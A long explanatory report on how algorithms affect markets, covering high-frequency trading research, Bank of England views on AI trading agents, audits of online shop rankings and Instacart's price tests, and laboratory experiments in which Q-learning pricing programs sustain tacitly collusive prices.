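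Hall (2024) points out in *Monsters in the deep?* that traders aim for the highest return, while the common good is a stable, efficient market. Jonathan Hall is an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the British financial system as a whole. He writes that markets let people pass financial risks to each other and that they produce prices that others use to make decisions. People therefore need trading to be cheap and prices to be informative, which most research measures, but they also need both to last when markets come under stress.

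### Spreads, liquidity and efficient prices

Suppose the best offer to buy a share is £9.99 and the best offer to sell is £10.01. The two-pence gap is the *spread*, which is 0.2% of the price, or 20 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of 1%). Someone who buys immediately pays £10.01, a penny above the midpoint, and that penny goes to the trader who posted the offer. If the buyer was better informed than the trader and the midpoint soon rises to £10.006, the trader keeps only 0.4 pence of that penny. Researchers call the 0.6 pence she loses the *price impact* of the trade.

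*Liquidity* is how easily people can trade large amounts quickly without moving the price much. The spread measures it well for a small order, but a fund selling a million shares also needs to know how many buyers are waiting below the best price. *Price efficiency* is how fully prices reflect the available information. Nobody can observe the correct price, so researchers infer it from later prices. They treat a lasting price change as a response to information and one that soon reverses as an error.

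### Automated quoting in New York

Spreads fell as algorithmic trading grew, but in those years computers also became cheaper and American exchanges began to quote prices in cents instead of sixteenths of a dollar. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, used a change at the New York Stock Exchange to separate these causes. Until 2003, clerks at the exchange sent out new best prices by hand. The exchange then introduced autoquote, software that sent them out automatically and so gave trading algorithms fresher prices to act on. The exchange started with six large stocks on 29 January 2003, added more than 200 over the next two months and switched on the rest on 27 May. During the rollout, the researchers could compare stocks with and without autoquote on the same days, so news that moved the whole market affected both groups.

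The researchers couldn't see which orders came from algorithms, so they used the number of electronic messages relative to the value traded as a proxy for algorithmic trading, because algorithms send and cancel many orders. For the largest fifth of stocks, messages rose from about 35 a minute in 2001 to about 250 by the end of 2005.

More algorithmic trading narrowed spreads, mainly in large stocks, by reducing price impact. This is probably because a program can update an old offer before a better-informed trader takes it. In the example above, the buyer's cost might fall from 1 penny to 0.8 pence while the price impact falls from 0.6 to 0.3. The trader who posted the offer would then keep 0.5 pence instead of 0.4. Hendershott and colleagues found that traders who posted offers did keep more, so investors did not get the full benefit at first.

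This is good evidence that algorithms made trading cheaper, because the timing of autoquote suggests that they caused the change. However, the exchange introduced autoquote for active stocks first instead of choosing stocks at random, and autoquote also gave people trading at screens fresher prices. The results for small stocks were unclear. Share prices were generally rising at the time, and the researchers left open whether algorithms would help as much in a turbulent market.

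### Fast traders and price discovery

Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan (2014), in *High-Frequency Trading and Price Discovery*, studied whether fast traders push prices towards the right level or away from it. They used Nasdaq records of trades in 120 stocks in 2008 and 2009, which marked the trades of 26 high-frequency firms. Their model splits each price into a lasting value and a temporary error:

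price = value + error

value = previous value + κ × (fast traders' net buying) + other news

error = φ × (previous error) + ψ × (fast traders' net buying) + other disturbances

A positive κ means fast traders tend to buy when the lasting value is rising. A negative ψ means they tend to buy when the price is temporarily too low and sell when it is temporarily too high. For example, suppose good news raises a share's value from £10.00 to £10.04, and a large buy order then pushes the price to £10.07. A trader who buys at £10.01 and sells at £10.07 pushes the price towards the share's value both times.

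Overall, Brogaard and colleagues found that high-frequency traders traded in the direction of lasting price changes and against temporary pricing errors, even on the most volatile days. The benefit to price accuracy came from orders that immediately accepted another trader's offer. The offers that high-frequency traders posted themselves showed the opposite pattern, because other traders took them just before the price moved against the high-frequency traders.

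The records show who traded, but not what prices would have been without the fast firms. They also leave out high-frequency desks inside large banks, whose trades Nasdaq couldn't separate from the banks' other business. More importantly, the fast traders' orders predicted prices only a few seconds ahead. Someone who will hold a share for ten years gains very little from a price that is right three seconds sooner, and that improvement may come at the expense of slower traders who sell too cheaply.

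### Races between fast traders

In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) estimated what slower traders pay. When news makes a posted offer out of date, several fast firms may try to take it while the trader who posted it tries to cancel it. Ordinary market data contain only the winner's trade, so the researchers obtained the London Stock Exchange's message records, which also include failed attempts. They could identify a race when one firm's order succeeded and another firm's order for the same shares failed a few millionths of a second later.

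The data covered 43 trading days in 2015. Each share in the FTSE 100 index had about one race a minute, and races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. A person takes about a quarter of a second to react, at least 25,000 times as long, so nobody could review a decision made in a race. Races made up about 20% of trading volume, and six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses.

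The average race was worth about half a tick, the smallest amount a price can change. Races cost investors about 0.5 basis points of the value traded, or £500 on a £10 million order. The researchers estimated that the total across the world's stock markets was about $5 billion a year. They also calculated that a market designed to prevent races would cut trading costs by 17%. One such design collects orders for a moment and then executes them together, so arriving first brings no advantage.

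The study identifies the cost of one practice on one exchange. It doesn't include what firms spend on faster equipment, or the benefits of automation that the New York study found. The two results are compatible because algorithms can make trading cheaper than it was with clerks and still leave it more expensive than it needs to be.

### Traders that use machine learning

None of these studies separates learned models from fixed rules. European transaction reports include a code for the algorithm that made a decision, but the code doesn't show whether the algorithm learned from data. An experiment like the one in New York would need a date on which algorithms that learn from data began trading some stocks but not others.

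Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mostly about adoption. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) reports that firms already use decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, to improve the forecasts behind their trading. It also cites an International Monetary Fund finding that more than half of the patents filed by high-frequency and algorithmic trading firms now relate to AI. A patent shows what a firm is working on, which may differ greatly from what it uses. CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* cites a Cambridge survey in which 52% of finance firms used AI agents, but that includes every use, from customer service to coding.

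Researchers have mainly used simulated markets to study how trading algorithms that learn affect prices, as Dou, Goldstein and Ji did in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025). The evidence that the algorithms of 2003 to 2015 made ordinary trading cheaper is much stronger than the evidence for any claim about today's learned models.

### Good averages and rare losses

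An average over many days can also hide a market that fails when people most need it. Suppose a share has a spread of one penny on 1,259 of the 1,260 trading days in five years and a spread of £1 on the remaining day. Its average spread is just under 1.08 pence. A second share, with a spread of 1.2 pence every day, looks worse on average, but a fund that has to sell a million shares on the bad day loses £500,000 to the spread on the first share and £6,000 on the second. The American flash crash of May 2010 lasted less than an hour, so it would barely affect that year's average spread.

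The same problem applies to a single strategy. Suppose a program gains £10,000 on every ordinary day but loses £12 million on a rare bad day. The table shows the program's average result for different chances of a bad day, and how likely it is to go five years without one.

| Chance of a bad day | Average result per day | Chance of a clean five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | £14,020 loss | 8% |
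| 1 in 1,000 | £2,010 loss | 28% |
| 1 in 2,000 | £3,995 gain | 53% |
| 1 in 5,000 | £7,598 gain | 78% |

After five years without a bad day, all four programs have the same record of £12.6 million in profit and no losing days. The required-miles formula from the crash research gives 95% confidence that the chance of a bad day is below 3.0/1,260, or about 1 in 420. That limit isn't very reassuring, because the program loses money on average unless the chance is below about 1 in 1,200. Showing that would take a little over 14 years without a bad day, and the market would have to stay the same throughout.

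A cap on losses makes the record far more useful. If limits on the program's holdings keep its worst loss to £3 million, it breaks even when the chance of a bad day is about 1 in 300. Five years without a bad day are then enough to show, with 95% confidence, that it makes money on average. The size of the worst loss can't be worked out from the record, only from what the program holds and how far prices could move.

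Records from more firms help only if the firms fail independently. Suppose 100 firms run the program, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a bad day on any trading day. If their bad days are unrelated, about 72 firms will have at least one within five years, and the danger will be obvious. If the same events hit all 100 firms, there is a 28% chance that every firm will have a clean record after five years. A regulator would then have 126,000 clean trading days to study but would know no more than if she had studied one firm. Each firm's loss on a shared bad day would probably also exceed £12 million, because 100 programs selling at once would drive the price down further.

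There is some evidence that high-frequency traders behave differently when several stocks move sharply at once. Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues (2018), in *High Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements*, looked at the most extreme ten-second price changes. When a single stock moved sharply, high-frequency firms on average traded against the movement, which helps to steady the price. When several stocks did so at once, the firms took more liquidity than they supplied. The study found little evidence that the firms caused the movements, but it suggests that their record of steadying single stocks is a poor guide to how they trade when several move together.

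Human traders can build up the same kind of misleading record. Hall recalls the hedge fund LTCM, whose founders included Nobel prize winners. Its success in the mid-1990s led banks and other funds to hire mathematicians for similar trades. Hall, then a young trader, remembers a general belief that anyone clever enough could make free money in the markets. After about four years of success, financial crises in Asia and Russia almost destroyed LTCM, and the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, had to coordinate a rescue.

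### The Bank of England's assessments

The Financial Policy Committee has assessed AI in finance three times in 2026. The first assessment is in the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), published in April. The other two are in the July and November editions of the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026). Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) summarises what the committee wrote about agents in November.

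| 2026 | What the committee observed | What it feared |
|---|---|---|
| April | Firms had not adopted generative AI or AI agents in a way that endangered the financial system | The danger could grow quickly as firms expanded their use |
| July | Trading firms used more autonomous AI mainly for research, coding support and surveillance | If firms let AI trade more directly, many of them could act alike |
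| November | Agents had only a limited part in the most important financial functions, and recent incidents had shown how hard agents are to control | Agents reacting to similar information could speed up withdrawals and make markets more volatile |

Most of the observations about trading are of firms holding back. The Bank said in July that they do so because they find it hard to predict what these systems will do, and to test and limit them in fast-changing markets. The November report links the incidents with agents to cyber and operational risks. The incidents are reasons to be careful with agents in general, but not evidence that trading agents have disrupted a market.

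The committee did see many investors sell together in 2026, though it didn't attribute this to AI. After war broke out in the Middle East, some hedge funds abandoned positions they had in common and cut their net borrowing against British government bonds by 21%, or £19 billion. This amplified the rise in the government's borrowing costs, but the market kept working. The committee was concerned that a small number of funds had borrowed heavily to follow similar strategies. That similarity would have been a problem whether people or software made the decisions.

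Hall warns about what could happen if AI made strategies more alike. In November 2026 he said that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). A year earlier he had told MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time, according to the journalist Les Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. The two statements are consistent because the later one is about future risks.

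In his 2024 speech, Hall explains part of this fear. Investors move their money to whatever trades best, so if one type of learned model wins in calm years, other approaches lose funding. The market may then price shares more accurately but have fewer traders who would react differently to a shock. A program that analyses other people's orders could add to the damage. If it predicts more selling, it can profit by selling a share that is already too cheap, which pushes the price further below its value. Hall calls his view that learning programs would become more alike an intuition, and accepts that they might be as varied as human traders.

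Other central bankers share this fear. Sarah Breeden said in June that agents could make markets more volatile if they responded similarly to the same triggers. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reports that Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, warned of herding and market manipulation in November. The Federal Reserve had just found that 87% of the contacts it surveyed considered AI a salient risk. Those contacts were worried about cyberattacks, the financing of AI companies and a fall in share prices, so the figure doesn't measure concern about trading programs.

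The July report also raises the question of whether regulators could see dangerous collective behaviour in time to contain it. The Bank is trying to learn more from simulations, and it told MPs in April that its tests would focus on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). Until regulators can tell how similar firms' models are, a quiet year in the markets is weak evidence of safety, as is the trading program's clean record.

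## Field experiments and outside audits of online shops

Online shops can run experiments that would be hard to arrange for driverless cars. A shop can show one version of its software to half its visitors and another to the rest at the same time, then compare what each group clicks on and buys. The comparison is usually reliable, but clicks and sales don't show whether shoppers got good products at a fair price, which is much harder to measure.

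### What an A/B test measures

In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns the users of a live service to one of two versions. Suppose a shop sends 500,000 visitors to its old ranking program and 500,000 to a new one. In the old group 3.0% buy something, and in the new group 3.1%, a difference of 500 sales. Because the assignment was random, the groups should be alike in income, taste and everything else, so the difference must be due to either luck or the new program. The standard error, which is the typical size of a gap due to luck, is √(2 × 0.0305 × 0.9695/500,000), or about 0.034 percentage points. The observed gap is nearly three times as large, so luck is an unlikely explanation. With 50,000 visitors in each group, the standard error would be 0.11 points, and luck could easily explain the same gap.

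Random assignment shows what caused the extra sales, but not whether they benefited customers. Suppose customers make 15,000 purchases through the old ranking and return 20% of them, and make 15,500 through the new one and return 24%. They keep 12,000 purchases from the old ranking but only 11,780 from the new one, even though the new one sold more. A shop that counts returns will notice this, but it won't notice when a customer keeps a worse product than she could have bought.

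Companies may also stop measuring too early. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, describe a short-video platform that wanted people to sleep more. Between 1 and 5 a.m., for a random group of users, the platform raised the ranking of videos in which celebrities urged viewers to rest. During the campaign week, those users' late-night viewing rose 14.75% and their total use rose 2.18%, and use stayed higher for weeks afterward. The likely reason is that the recommender had shown some users too few celebrity videos to detect their interest. The campaign supplied the missing data, and the recommender then showed those users more celebrity videos.

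A shop that promotes one brand for a week could change its later recommendations in the same way, and a test that ended with the promotion would not detect the change. The viewing figures also do not show whether viewers were glad of the extra videos.

### Clicks that would have happened anyway

Shops often credit a recommender with every page view that starts with a click on a recommendation. That method attributes roughly 10 to 30% of a site's activity to recommenders, but it can count views that would have happened anyway. Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, give the example of a shopper looking at winter gloves who clicks on a recommended hat but may well have been about to search for one.

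To estimate how many clicks a recommendation causes, researchers used browsing records from 2.1 million people who had installed Microsoft's Bing toolbar and agreed to share their history. The records contained 23.4 million visits to Amazon product pages over nine months in 2013 and 2014. The researchers looked for days when visits to a product jumped to at least five times the usual number, for instance after a book's author appeared on television. They kept the cases where direct visits to the recommended products stayed fairly steady. Steady direct traffic suggests that interest in those products hadn't risen on its own and that the recommendation caused the extra clicks on them.

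Suppose the glove page normally has 100 visitors a day, and 12 of them click on the recommended hat. One day it has 600 visitors and 27 clicks. The 500 extra visitors brought 15 extra clicks, a rate of 3%. At that rate, the recommendation causes three of the 12 clicks on an ordinary day, and the other nine people would have found the hat without it. This example is invented, but its proportions match the study's.

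Sharma and colleagues estimated from about 4,300 such surges that recommendations caused around 3% of a page's visitors to click, and that about a quarter of the clicks on recommendations would not have happened without them.

About 30% of visits to product pages came through recommendations. If recommendations caused a quarter of all these visits too, they caused only 7 or 8% of visits overall. This is close to the result of a randomised experiment in 2012, in which Belluf and colleagues switched recommendations on or off for 600,000 users of a Latin American shopping site. The recommendations raised page views per user by 5 to 9%.

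The estimate of a quarter comes from unusually popular products, including too many e-books, and from one type of recommendation, the list of what other customers also bought. Sharma and colleagues consider it an upper limit, partly because people would search harder on a site without recommendations. But they also required steady demand, which favoured less interesting recommendations and would make the estimate too low. They measured page views rather than purchases because encryption hid the payment pages.

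The nine clicks that would have happened anyway still had some value, because each saved a shopper a search. They are a problem mainly for a manager who believes the recommender brought in 30% of the traffic.

### Variety and value to the buyer

A recommender can also change which products people buy. Lee and Hosanagar (2019), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, studied this with a randomised field experiment at a large North American retailer. According to the summary in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020), individual shoppers' purchases stayed about as varied as before or became slightly more varied, while sales across the whole shop became less varied.

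A recommender can increase the variety each shopper buys while reducing the variety sold overall. For example, four shoppers might each have bought a different product, A, B, C or D. If the recommender leads all four to buy A and B instead, each shopper gets twice the variety, but nobody buys C or D. The makers of C and D lose sales, even if their products are just as good.

The effect of recommendations on the variety of sales seems to depend on the details. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes two randomised experiments by Matt and colleagues at an online music store. Recommendations based on the choices of similar customers made sales more varied in one experiment and less varied in the other.

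Variety is only a rough guide to whether shoppers are better off. Economists prefer *consumer surplus*, the difference between the most a buyer would have paid and the actual price. A buyer who would have paid £70 for shoes that cost £50 has a surplus of £20. Donnelly and colleagues (2024) estimated consumer surplus in a large field experiment on personalised rankings. According to *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026), shoppers gained substantially more from these rankings than from a list of bestsellers, although the gains were uneven. The experiment is the best evidence that personalised rankings can benefit buyers as well as shops.

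Nobody can observe the most a shopper would have paid, so researchers infer it from what people click and buy, on the assumption that people choose what is good for them. Anwar and Hardt dispute that assumption and show in a formal model how a recommender can exploit the gap between what tempts people and what satisfies them.

Research from 2026 has done more to define the missing measure than to gather data on it. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations*, which is about travel rather than shopping, defines regret as what the user lost by following a recommendation, whereas engineers usually define it as what the platform lost by making a poor one. The paper notes that only a few studies take the user's perspective.

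A shop could measure regret cheaply by asking buyers a month later whether they would make the same choice again. If 80% of 2,000 buyers said yes under the old ranking and 77% of 2,000 under the new one, chance alone would be unlikely to explain the difference. The survey would still miss regret among buyers who don't know what they missed, but it would reflect buyers' interests better than a count of sales.

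### Audits of Amazon

In an outside audit, outsiders act as customers, feeding the system inputs and recording what it does, because they can't assign the company's customers to different versions of it. Chen, Mislove and Wilson (2016), in *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace*, studied sellers who leave their pricing to software. Several sellers may offer the same product on Amazon, which features one of them in the "buy box", next to the button that adds the product to the basket. In two rounds of data collection, the researchers repeatedly recorded the prices of every seller of 1,641 bestselling products.

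Amazon doesn't label the sellers who use pricing software, so the researchers looked for sellers whose prices kept following another price, such as the lowest rival price. If the lowest rival price moves from £20 to £19 to £21, and the seller's own price moves from £19.99 to £18.99 to £20.99, a program is probably setting it. They found more than 500 such sellers. The method misses programs that respond to stock or demand instead of rivals' prices, so the true number was probably higher.

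Amazon was much more likely to feature sellers who used pricing software, even though their prices may have been higher, according to Northeastern University's *Northeastern researchers find that Amazon might not always be pitching you the best prices*. These sellers may also deliver faster or have better ratings, which many buyers would pay a little more for, so the finding doesn't prove that Amazon rewards automation. The audit is good evidence that the featured offer isn't always the cheapest, but weaker evidence of why. Chen and colleagues published their data and code, so others can test different explanations.

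A later audit, *Self-Preferencing at Amazon* (2023), tested whether Amazon favours its own brands in search results. Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay had volunteers install a browser extension that recorded their searches and the position of each product. Amazon's brands ranked higher than similar products from other companies. The advantage was 30 to 60% as large as that of sponsored products, whose sellers pay for their position.

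The comparison covers only qualities that the researchers could see. If shoppers like Amazon's batteries for a reason that doesn't appear on the page, a program that ranks by likely sales would put them higher without any favouritism. Amazon could check for favouritism with an A/B test that runs the ranking program without data on who owns each brand, but outsiders can't run that test.

### The Instacart price test

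In September 2025, three American non-profit groups tested whether shoppers on the grocery platform Instacart saw the same prices. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes how volunteers joined a video call, chose the same store, selected in-store pickup where it was available, put the same 18 to 20 items in their baskets, and took screenshots of the prices. A smaller group did the same in a conference room. The researchers analysed screenshots from 193 of the 437 participants, whose screenshots were complete and correct.

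They found more than one price for 74% of the items. Among those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest. A box of corn flakes at a Safeway in Washington cost $2.99, $3.49 or $3.69, depending on the shopper. Whole baskets differed less:

| Store | Lowest total | Highest total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeway, Seattle | $114.34 | $123.93 | 8.4% |
| Safeway, Washington (first) | $116.40 | $121.60 | 4.5% |
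| Safeway, Washington (second) | $105.08 | $109.80 | 4.5% |
| Target, North Canton | $84.43 | $90.47 | 7.2% |
| Target, Saint Paul | $81.24 | $86.78 | 6.8% |

The volunteers weren't typical Americans. This hardly affects the main finding, because two shoppers getting different prices at the same moment is enough to show that prices differed, but it matters more for estimates of how many people paid the higher prices.

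The groups' most quoted figure, $1,200 a year for a family of four, has much weaker support. Instacart estimates that such a family spends $17,424 a year on groceries, and $1,200 is about 7% of that. A family would lose that much only if it always got the most expensive basket and would otherwise have got the cheapest. In North Canton, where 63% of shoppers saw one of the two lowest totals, the average shopper paid about 2% more than the lowest, which would come to about $350 a year. In Seattle, only 8% got the lowest total, so the average difference was larger.

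Even these figures compare shoppers with the person who saw the lowest price in the test, since outsiders don't know what everyone would have paid without it. Instacart called the $1,200 claim "completely wrong" and said that some customers had seen prices slightly above the earlier price and others slightly below it. It also told the groups that most customers see the standard price. In Seattle, 62% of shoppers saw the highest price for a box of crackers, $4.89. If that was the standard price, everyone else in the test got a discount.

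Instacart also denied using personal data to set item prices and said it assigned customers to groups at random. The audit is consistent with this, since price differences by age, race, gender, income and past use of Instacart were small and not statistically significant. However, with an average of only 39 shoppers per store, the researchers could have missed modest differences. Kundu reports in *Instacart says it doesn't manipulate prices using AI* that prices varied with the customer's profile, but the audit did not find this.

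Instacart said that food brands may use data on customers' behaviour to choose discounts. The audit found that every shopper at one Safeway paid $4.99 for ketchup, but the crossed-out original price ranged from $5.29 to $5.59, so some people seemed to be getting a bigger discount than others.

These price tests were A/B tests, which Instacart clearly judged by sales and profit. It advertised the software behind them, Eversight, as a way for stores to raise sales by 1 to 3% and the profit on each additional sale by 2 to 5%. It also assured retailers that shoppers "are not aware that they're in an experiment".

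Instacart ended its price-testing programme on 22 December 2025, according to the Associated Press report *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (Fortune, 2025). It promised that two families buying the same items from the same store at the same time would see the same prices. Retailers can still charge different prices at different stores, and personalised promotions continue. Anyone with enough volunteers can check this promise by repeating the audit.

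New York's attorney general opened an inquiry into Instacart in January 2026. Some of the company's store pages carried a notice, required by state law, that an algorithm had set prices using the customer's personal data. Newsmax's *N.Y. AG Demands Instacart Hand Over Price Test Info* (2026) quotes Instacart's explanation that it uses information such as the delivery address to calculate fees.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, can order companies to provide evidence that volunteers cannot get. In October 2026 it ordered nine companies, including Instacart, Walmart, Target and Uber, to document the data and tools they use to set prices. The orders are part of a market study and are not a finding that any of the companies broke the law, according to James (2026) in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*. The FTC's earlier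 study of firms that supply pricing tools found that the tools could use a shopper's precise location, browsing history and even mouse movements (Fortune, 2026). Responses to the new orders should show which of these data the companies actually use.

### Pricing software and competition

Software can also raise prices for everyone. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (MacKay and Weinstein, 2022) describes research by MacKay and Zach Brown showing that competing pricing algorithms can keep prices above the competitive level without collusion.

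A simple pricing rule is enough to keep prices up. Suppose Shop A changes its prices once a week and sells a box of allergy tablets for £20. Shop B has a program that checks A's price every hour and undercuts it by £1. A could cut its price to £18 to win customers, but B would drop to £17 within the hour. A would lose £2 on every sale and gain hardly any customers, so it stays at £20 and B stays at £19. Laboratory experiments test a different possibility, that programs learn to keep prices up by themselves.

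Brown and MacKay collected hourly prices of allergy medicines from five large American online retailers. Some retailers changed prices within hours and others only once a week, and the faster ones reacted to the slower ones and charged less. The data don't show what the shops would have charged if none of them could react automatically to the others, so the researchers estimated those prices by fitting a model of competition to the data. Actual prices were about 5% higher than the estimates. The result's reliability depends on the model, particularly its assumptions about how shoppers respond to prices.

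Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They couldn't see which stations used it, so they looked for sudden changes in how often and how quickly a station adjusted its prices as signs of adoption. A station might have adopted the software because it expected higher profits anyway, so they predicted each station's adoption from that of other stations of the same brand, which probably reflects a decision at headquarters more than local conditions. In places with two competing stations, profit margins barely changed when only one adopted the software, but rose by 28% when both did, according to the 2020 version of the study.

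The petrol study is stronger evidence that software caused the increase, because a general rise in margins would have affected both kinds of place. The retail study is closer to the shops discussed here. Neither is evidence that pricing software always raises prices. A shop with no automated rival, for example, might use it mainly to clear old stock.

### Suspended sellers and refused refunds

Marketplaces use software to find counterfeiters and fraudsters among their sellers, and similar programs flag customers who seem to claim too many refunds. A mistaken suspension can put a small seller out of business, which is far worse than a shopper losing a few dollars to a wrong price. The stakes for one person are higher here than anywhere else in online retail, but there is little public data on these systems' errors.

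Even an accurate program can suspend many honest sellers, because fraud is rare. In a marketplace with one million honest sellers and 10,000 fraudulent ones, software that catches 95% of the fraudulent sellers and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones would suspend 9,500 fraudulent sellers and 10,000 honest ones. The company could truthfully report that the software is right about 99% of sellers, even though more than half of those it suspends have done nothing wrong.

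The company may not discover from its own figures that it has flagged honest sellers. It counts the complaints and refunds that fraud produces, but an honest seller who disappears looks much like a fraudster who got caught. Staff could pick flagged accounts at random and investigate them fully. If 60 out of 400 turned out to be honest, the error rate among flagged accounts would be 15%, give or take about 3.5 percentage points.

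Speed is a good reason to let software act first. A fraudster who takes 200 orders a day at £30 each can collect £12,000 in the two days a careful review might take. An honest seller who earns £100 a day loses £200 if staff restore her account after two days, but £6,000 if they take two months. So suspending first can be fair if review follows quickly and the seller knows what she has to disprove. Appeal rights matter because the company has little reason of its own to hurry.

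According to Kundu, the FTC announced in December 2025 that Instacart would pay $60 million to settle several allegations, including that it had failed to provide refunds under its "100% satisfaction guarantee". The case concerned the company's promises, so it is little evidence of how often software rejects valid refund claims.

### Competition and returns policies

Retailers can argue that customers don't need to understand a ranking or a price, because they can go to another shop or return what they bought. Some of Instacart's figures support this argument. Instacart reports that retailers that charged the same online as in their stores grew more than 10 percentage points faster on its platform than those that didn't, and kept customers better. These retailers chose their own policy and may have been growing faster for other reasons, but the figures suggest that shoppers notice high prices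 and leave. The National Retail Federation, an American trade group, says its members want to keep offering loyalty rewards, PBS reports. Many shoppers would be sorry to lose these rewards.

Competition can limit only the price differences that shoppers can see. An Instacart customer saw one price for her corn flakes, and it took several hundred volunteers to discover that other customers saw different ones. The company ended the tests within about two weeks of the results becoming public. In a survey by the same researchers, 72% of recent Instacart users said they didn't want different customers to pay different prices for any reason, according to James. That preference had little effect on the company until outsiders told customers about the tests.

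Returns policies protect a shopper whose shoes fall apart or don't fit, but they don't help her find a better pair that the ranking left out. She is also unlikely to return corn flakes because they cost 70 cents too much. Returns policies don't help suspended sellers, and moving to another marketplace helps them only if enough customers shop there. Buyers may soon have fewer alternatives too, since DoorDash plans to buy Instacart for about $17 billion. Law360's *Tech Prices, Driver Networks Hang Over DoorDash Tie-Up* reports that antitrust observers expect close scrutiny of the deal because both companies deliver groceries and restaurant meals.

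## Laboratory experiments with software that trades, sets prices and shops

The economists who studied German petrol stations could see profit margins rise, but not what the pricing programs were doing. In a laboratory, researchers can build the whole market. They write the rule that turns prices into sales, choose the programs that compete, and rerun any moment with one thing changed. This lets them find out what causes a high price and how the programs keep it there, but not how often programs keep prices high in real markets, because the results depend on the market they built.

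### How two simple programs kept prices high

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market with two sellers. Each item costs its seller £1 to supply (the paper uses no currency). A cheaper item attracts more customers but never all of them, and some customers buy nothing. With 100 customers, the formula for demand gives these profits:

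| Prices | Seller A's profit | Seller B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge £1.47 | £22 | £22 |
| Both charge £1.92 | £34 | £34 |
| A cuts to £1.66, B stays at £1.92 | £41 | £20 |

The competitive price is £1.47, at which neither seller can gain by changing its price if the other doesn't. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge £1.92. If both sellers are charging £1.92, A can earn an extra £7 by cutting its price to £1.66. But if B responds and both earn only £22 in the next period, A loses £12, more than it gained. A seller that expects this response does better to leave its price unchanged. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices above the competitive level in this way without an agreement.

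The programs started with no knowledge of the market. They used Q-learning, a method that learns by trial and error and stores what it has learned in a table. Each row of the table is a situation, here the two prices charged in the last period. Each column is a price the program could charge now, and each cell contains an estimate of all the future profit that would follow. With 15 possible prices, there are 225 situations and 3,375 cells. In every period the program does the following:

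1. It finds the row for last period's prices.
2. It charges the price with the highest estimate in that row, or sometimes a price picked at random. Random picks are very common at first and gradually die out.
3. It records its profit and the new pair of prices.
4. It updates the one cell it used:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate in the new row)

Here α is the learning rate, 0.15 in the main runs, and δ is a number below 1 that makes later profit count for less. Suppose the old estimate is £600, the profit is £33, and the best estimate in the new row is worth £580 after it is multiplied by δ. The new estimate is 0.85 × £600 + 0.15 × £613, or £601.95. One period changes one cell by about £2, so learning is very slow.

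Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and random exploration, with 1,000 sessions for each. Each session ran until neither program's choices had changed for 100,000 periods. Average profits ended up 70 to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, because poorly trained programs may have missed a chance to undercut each other. The researchers therefore forced one trained program to cut its price for a single period, then let both continue as before. The other program cut its own price in the next period. If both had been charging £1.78, for example, the other program cut its price to about £1.54. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the program forced to cut its price made less profit than if it had kept its price.

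After a small forced price cut, both programs set even lower prices in the next period before returning to their usual price. Programs that were merely drifting back wouldn't do that. The extra profit also mostly disappeared when the researchers removed the programs' memory of past prices. Reducing δ, the weight the programs gave to later profit, to 0.35 cut the profit gain from over 80% to 16%. Retaliation can't deter a program that has no record of past prices or gives later profit little weight, so these results are strong evidence that retaliation kept prices high in this market.

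The gain fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. In early experiments with human subjects, tacit collusion was common with two sellers and almost unknown with four, though in some later experiments groups of three or four people did as well as the programs.

### Learning time and program design

The most practical objection is that no shop could wait for such a program to learn. At mid-range settings, the programs took an average of 850,000 periods to learn. That would be 97 years for a shop that changed its prices every hour, or 19 months for one that changed them every minute. The shop would charge random prices for much of that time. Calvano and colleagues reply that prices start to rise much earlier, but they accept that the time scale is an open issue. A firm could train its program in a simulator first, but the simulated rivals may behave differently from real ones.

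Other economists doubt that the programs collude at all. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) summarises the dispute. Den Boer and colleagues, and separately Abada and Lambin, showed that prices can look collusive only because the programs explored too little. Banchio and Mantegazza traced similar outcomes to the structure of the learning rule. Asker and colleagues found that prices depend on whether a program also learns from prices it did not charge. Suppose a program charged £1.78 while its rival charged £1.66. A Q-learning program updates only its estimate for £1.78. A different design also calculates what it would have earned at every other price and updates those estimates, so it quickly learns that undercutting is profitable.

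Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues reply in *Algorithmic Collusion* that the disagreement comes from how the programs explore, and that with random exploration even programs that update one price at a time learn to collude genuinely. The forced price cuts support their view of their own programs. But the critics have shown that programs that learn don't automatically collude. This is mildly encouraging, because it means a firm could choose a design that competes.

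### Language models as sellers

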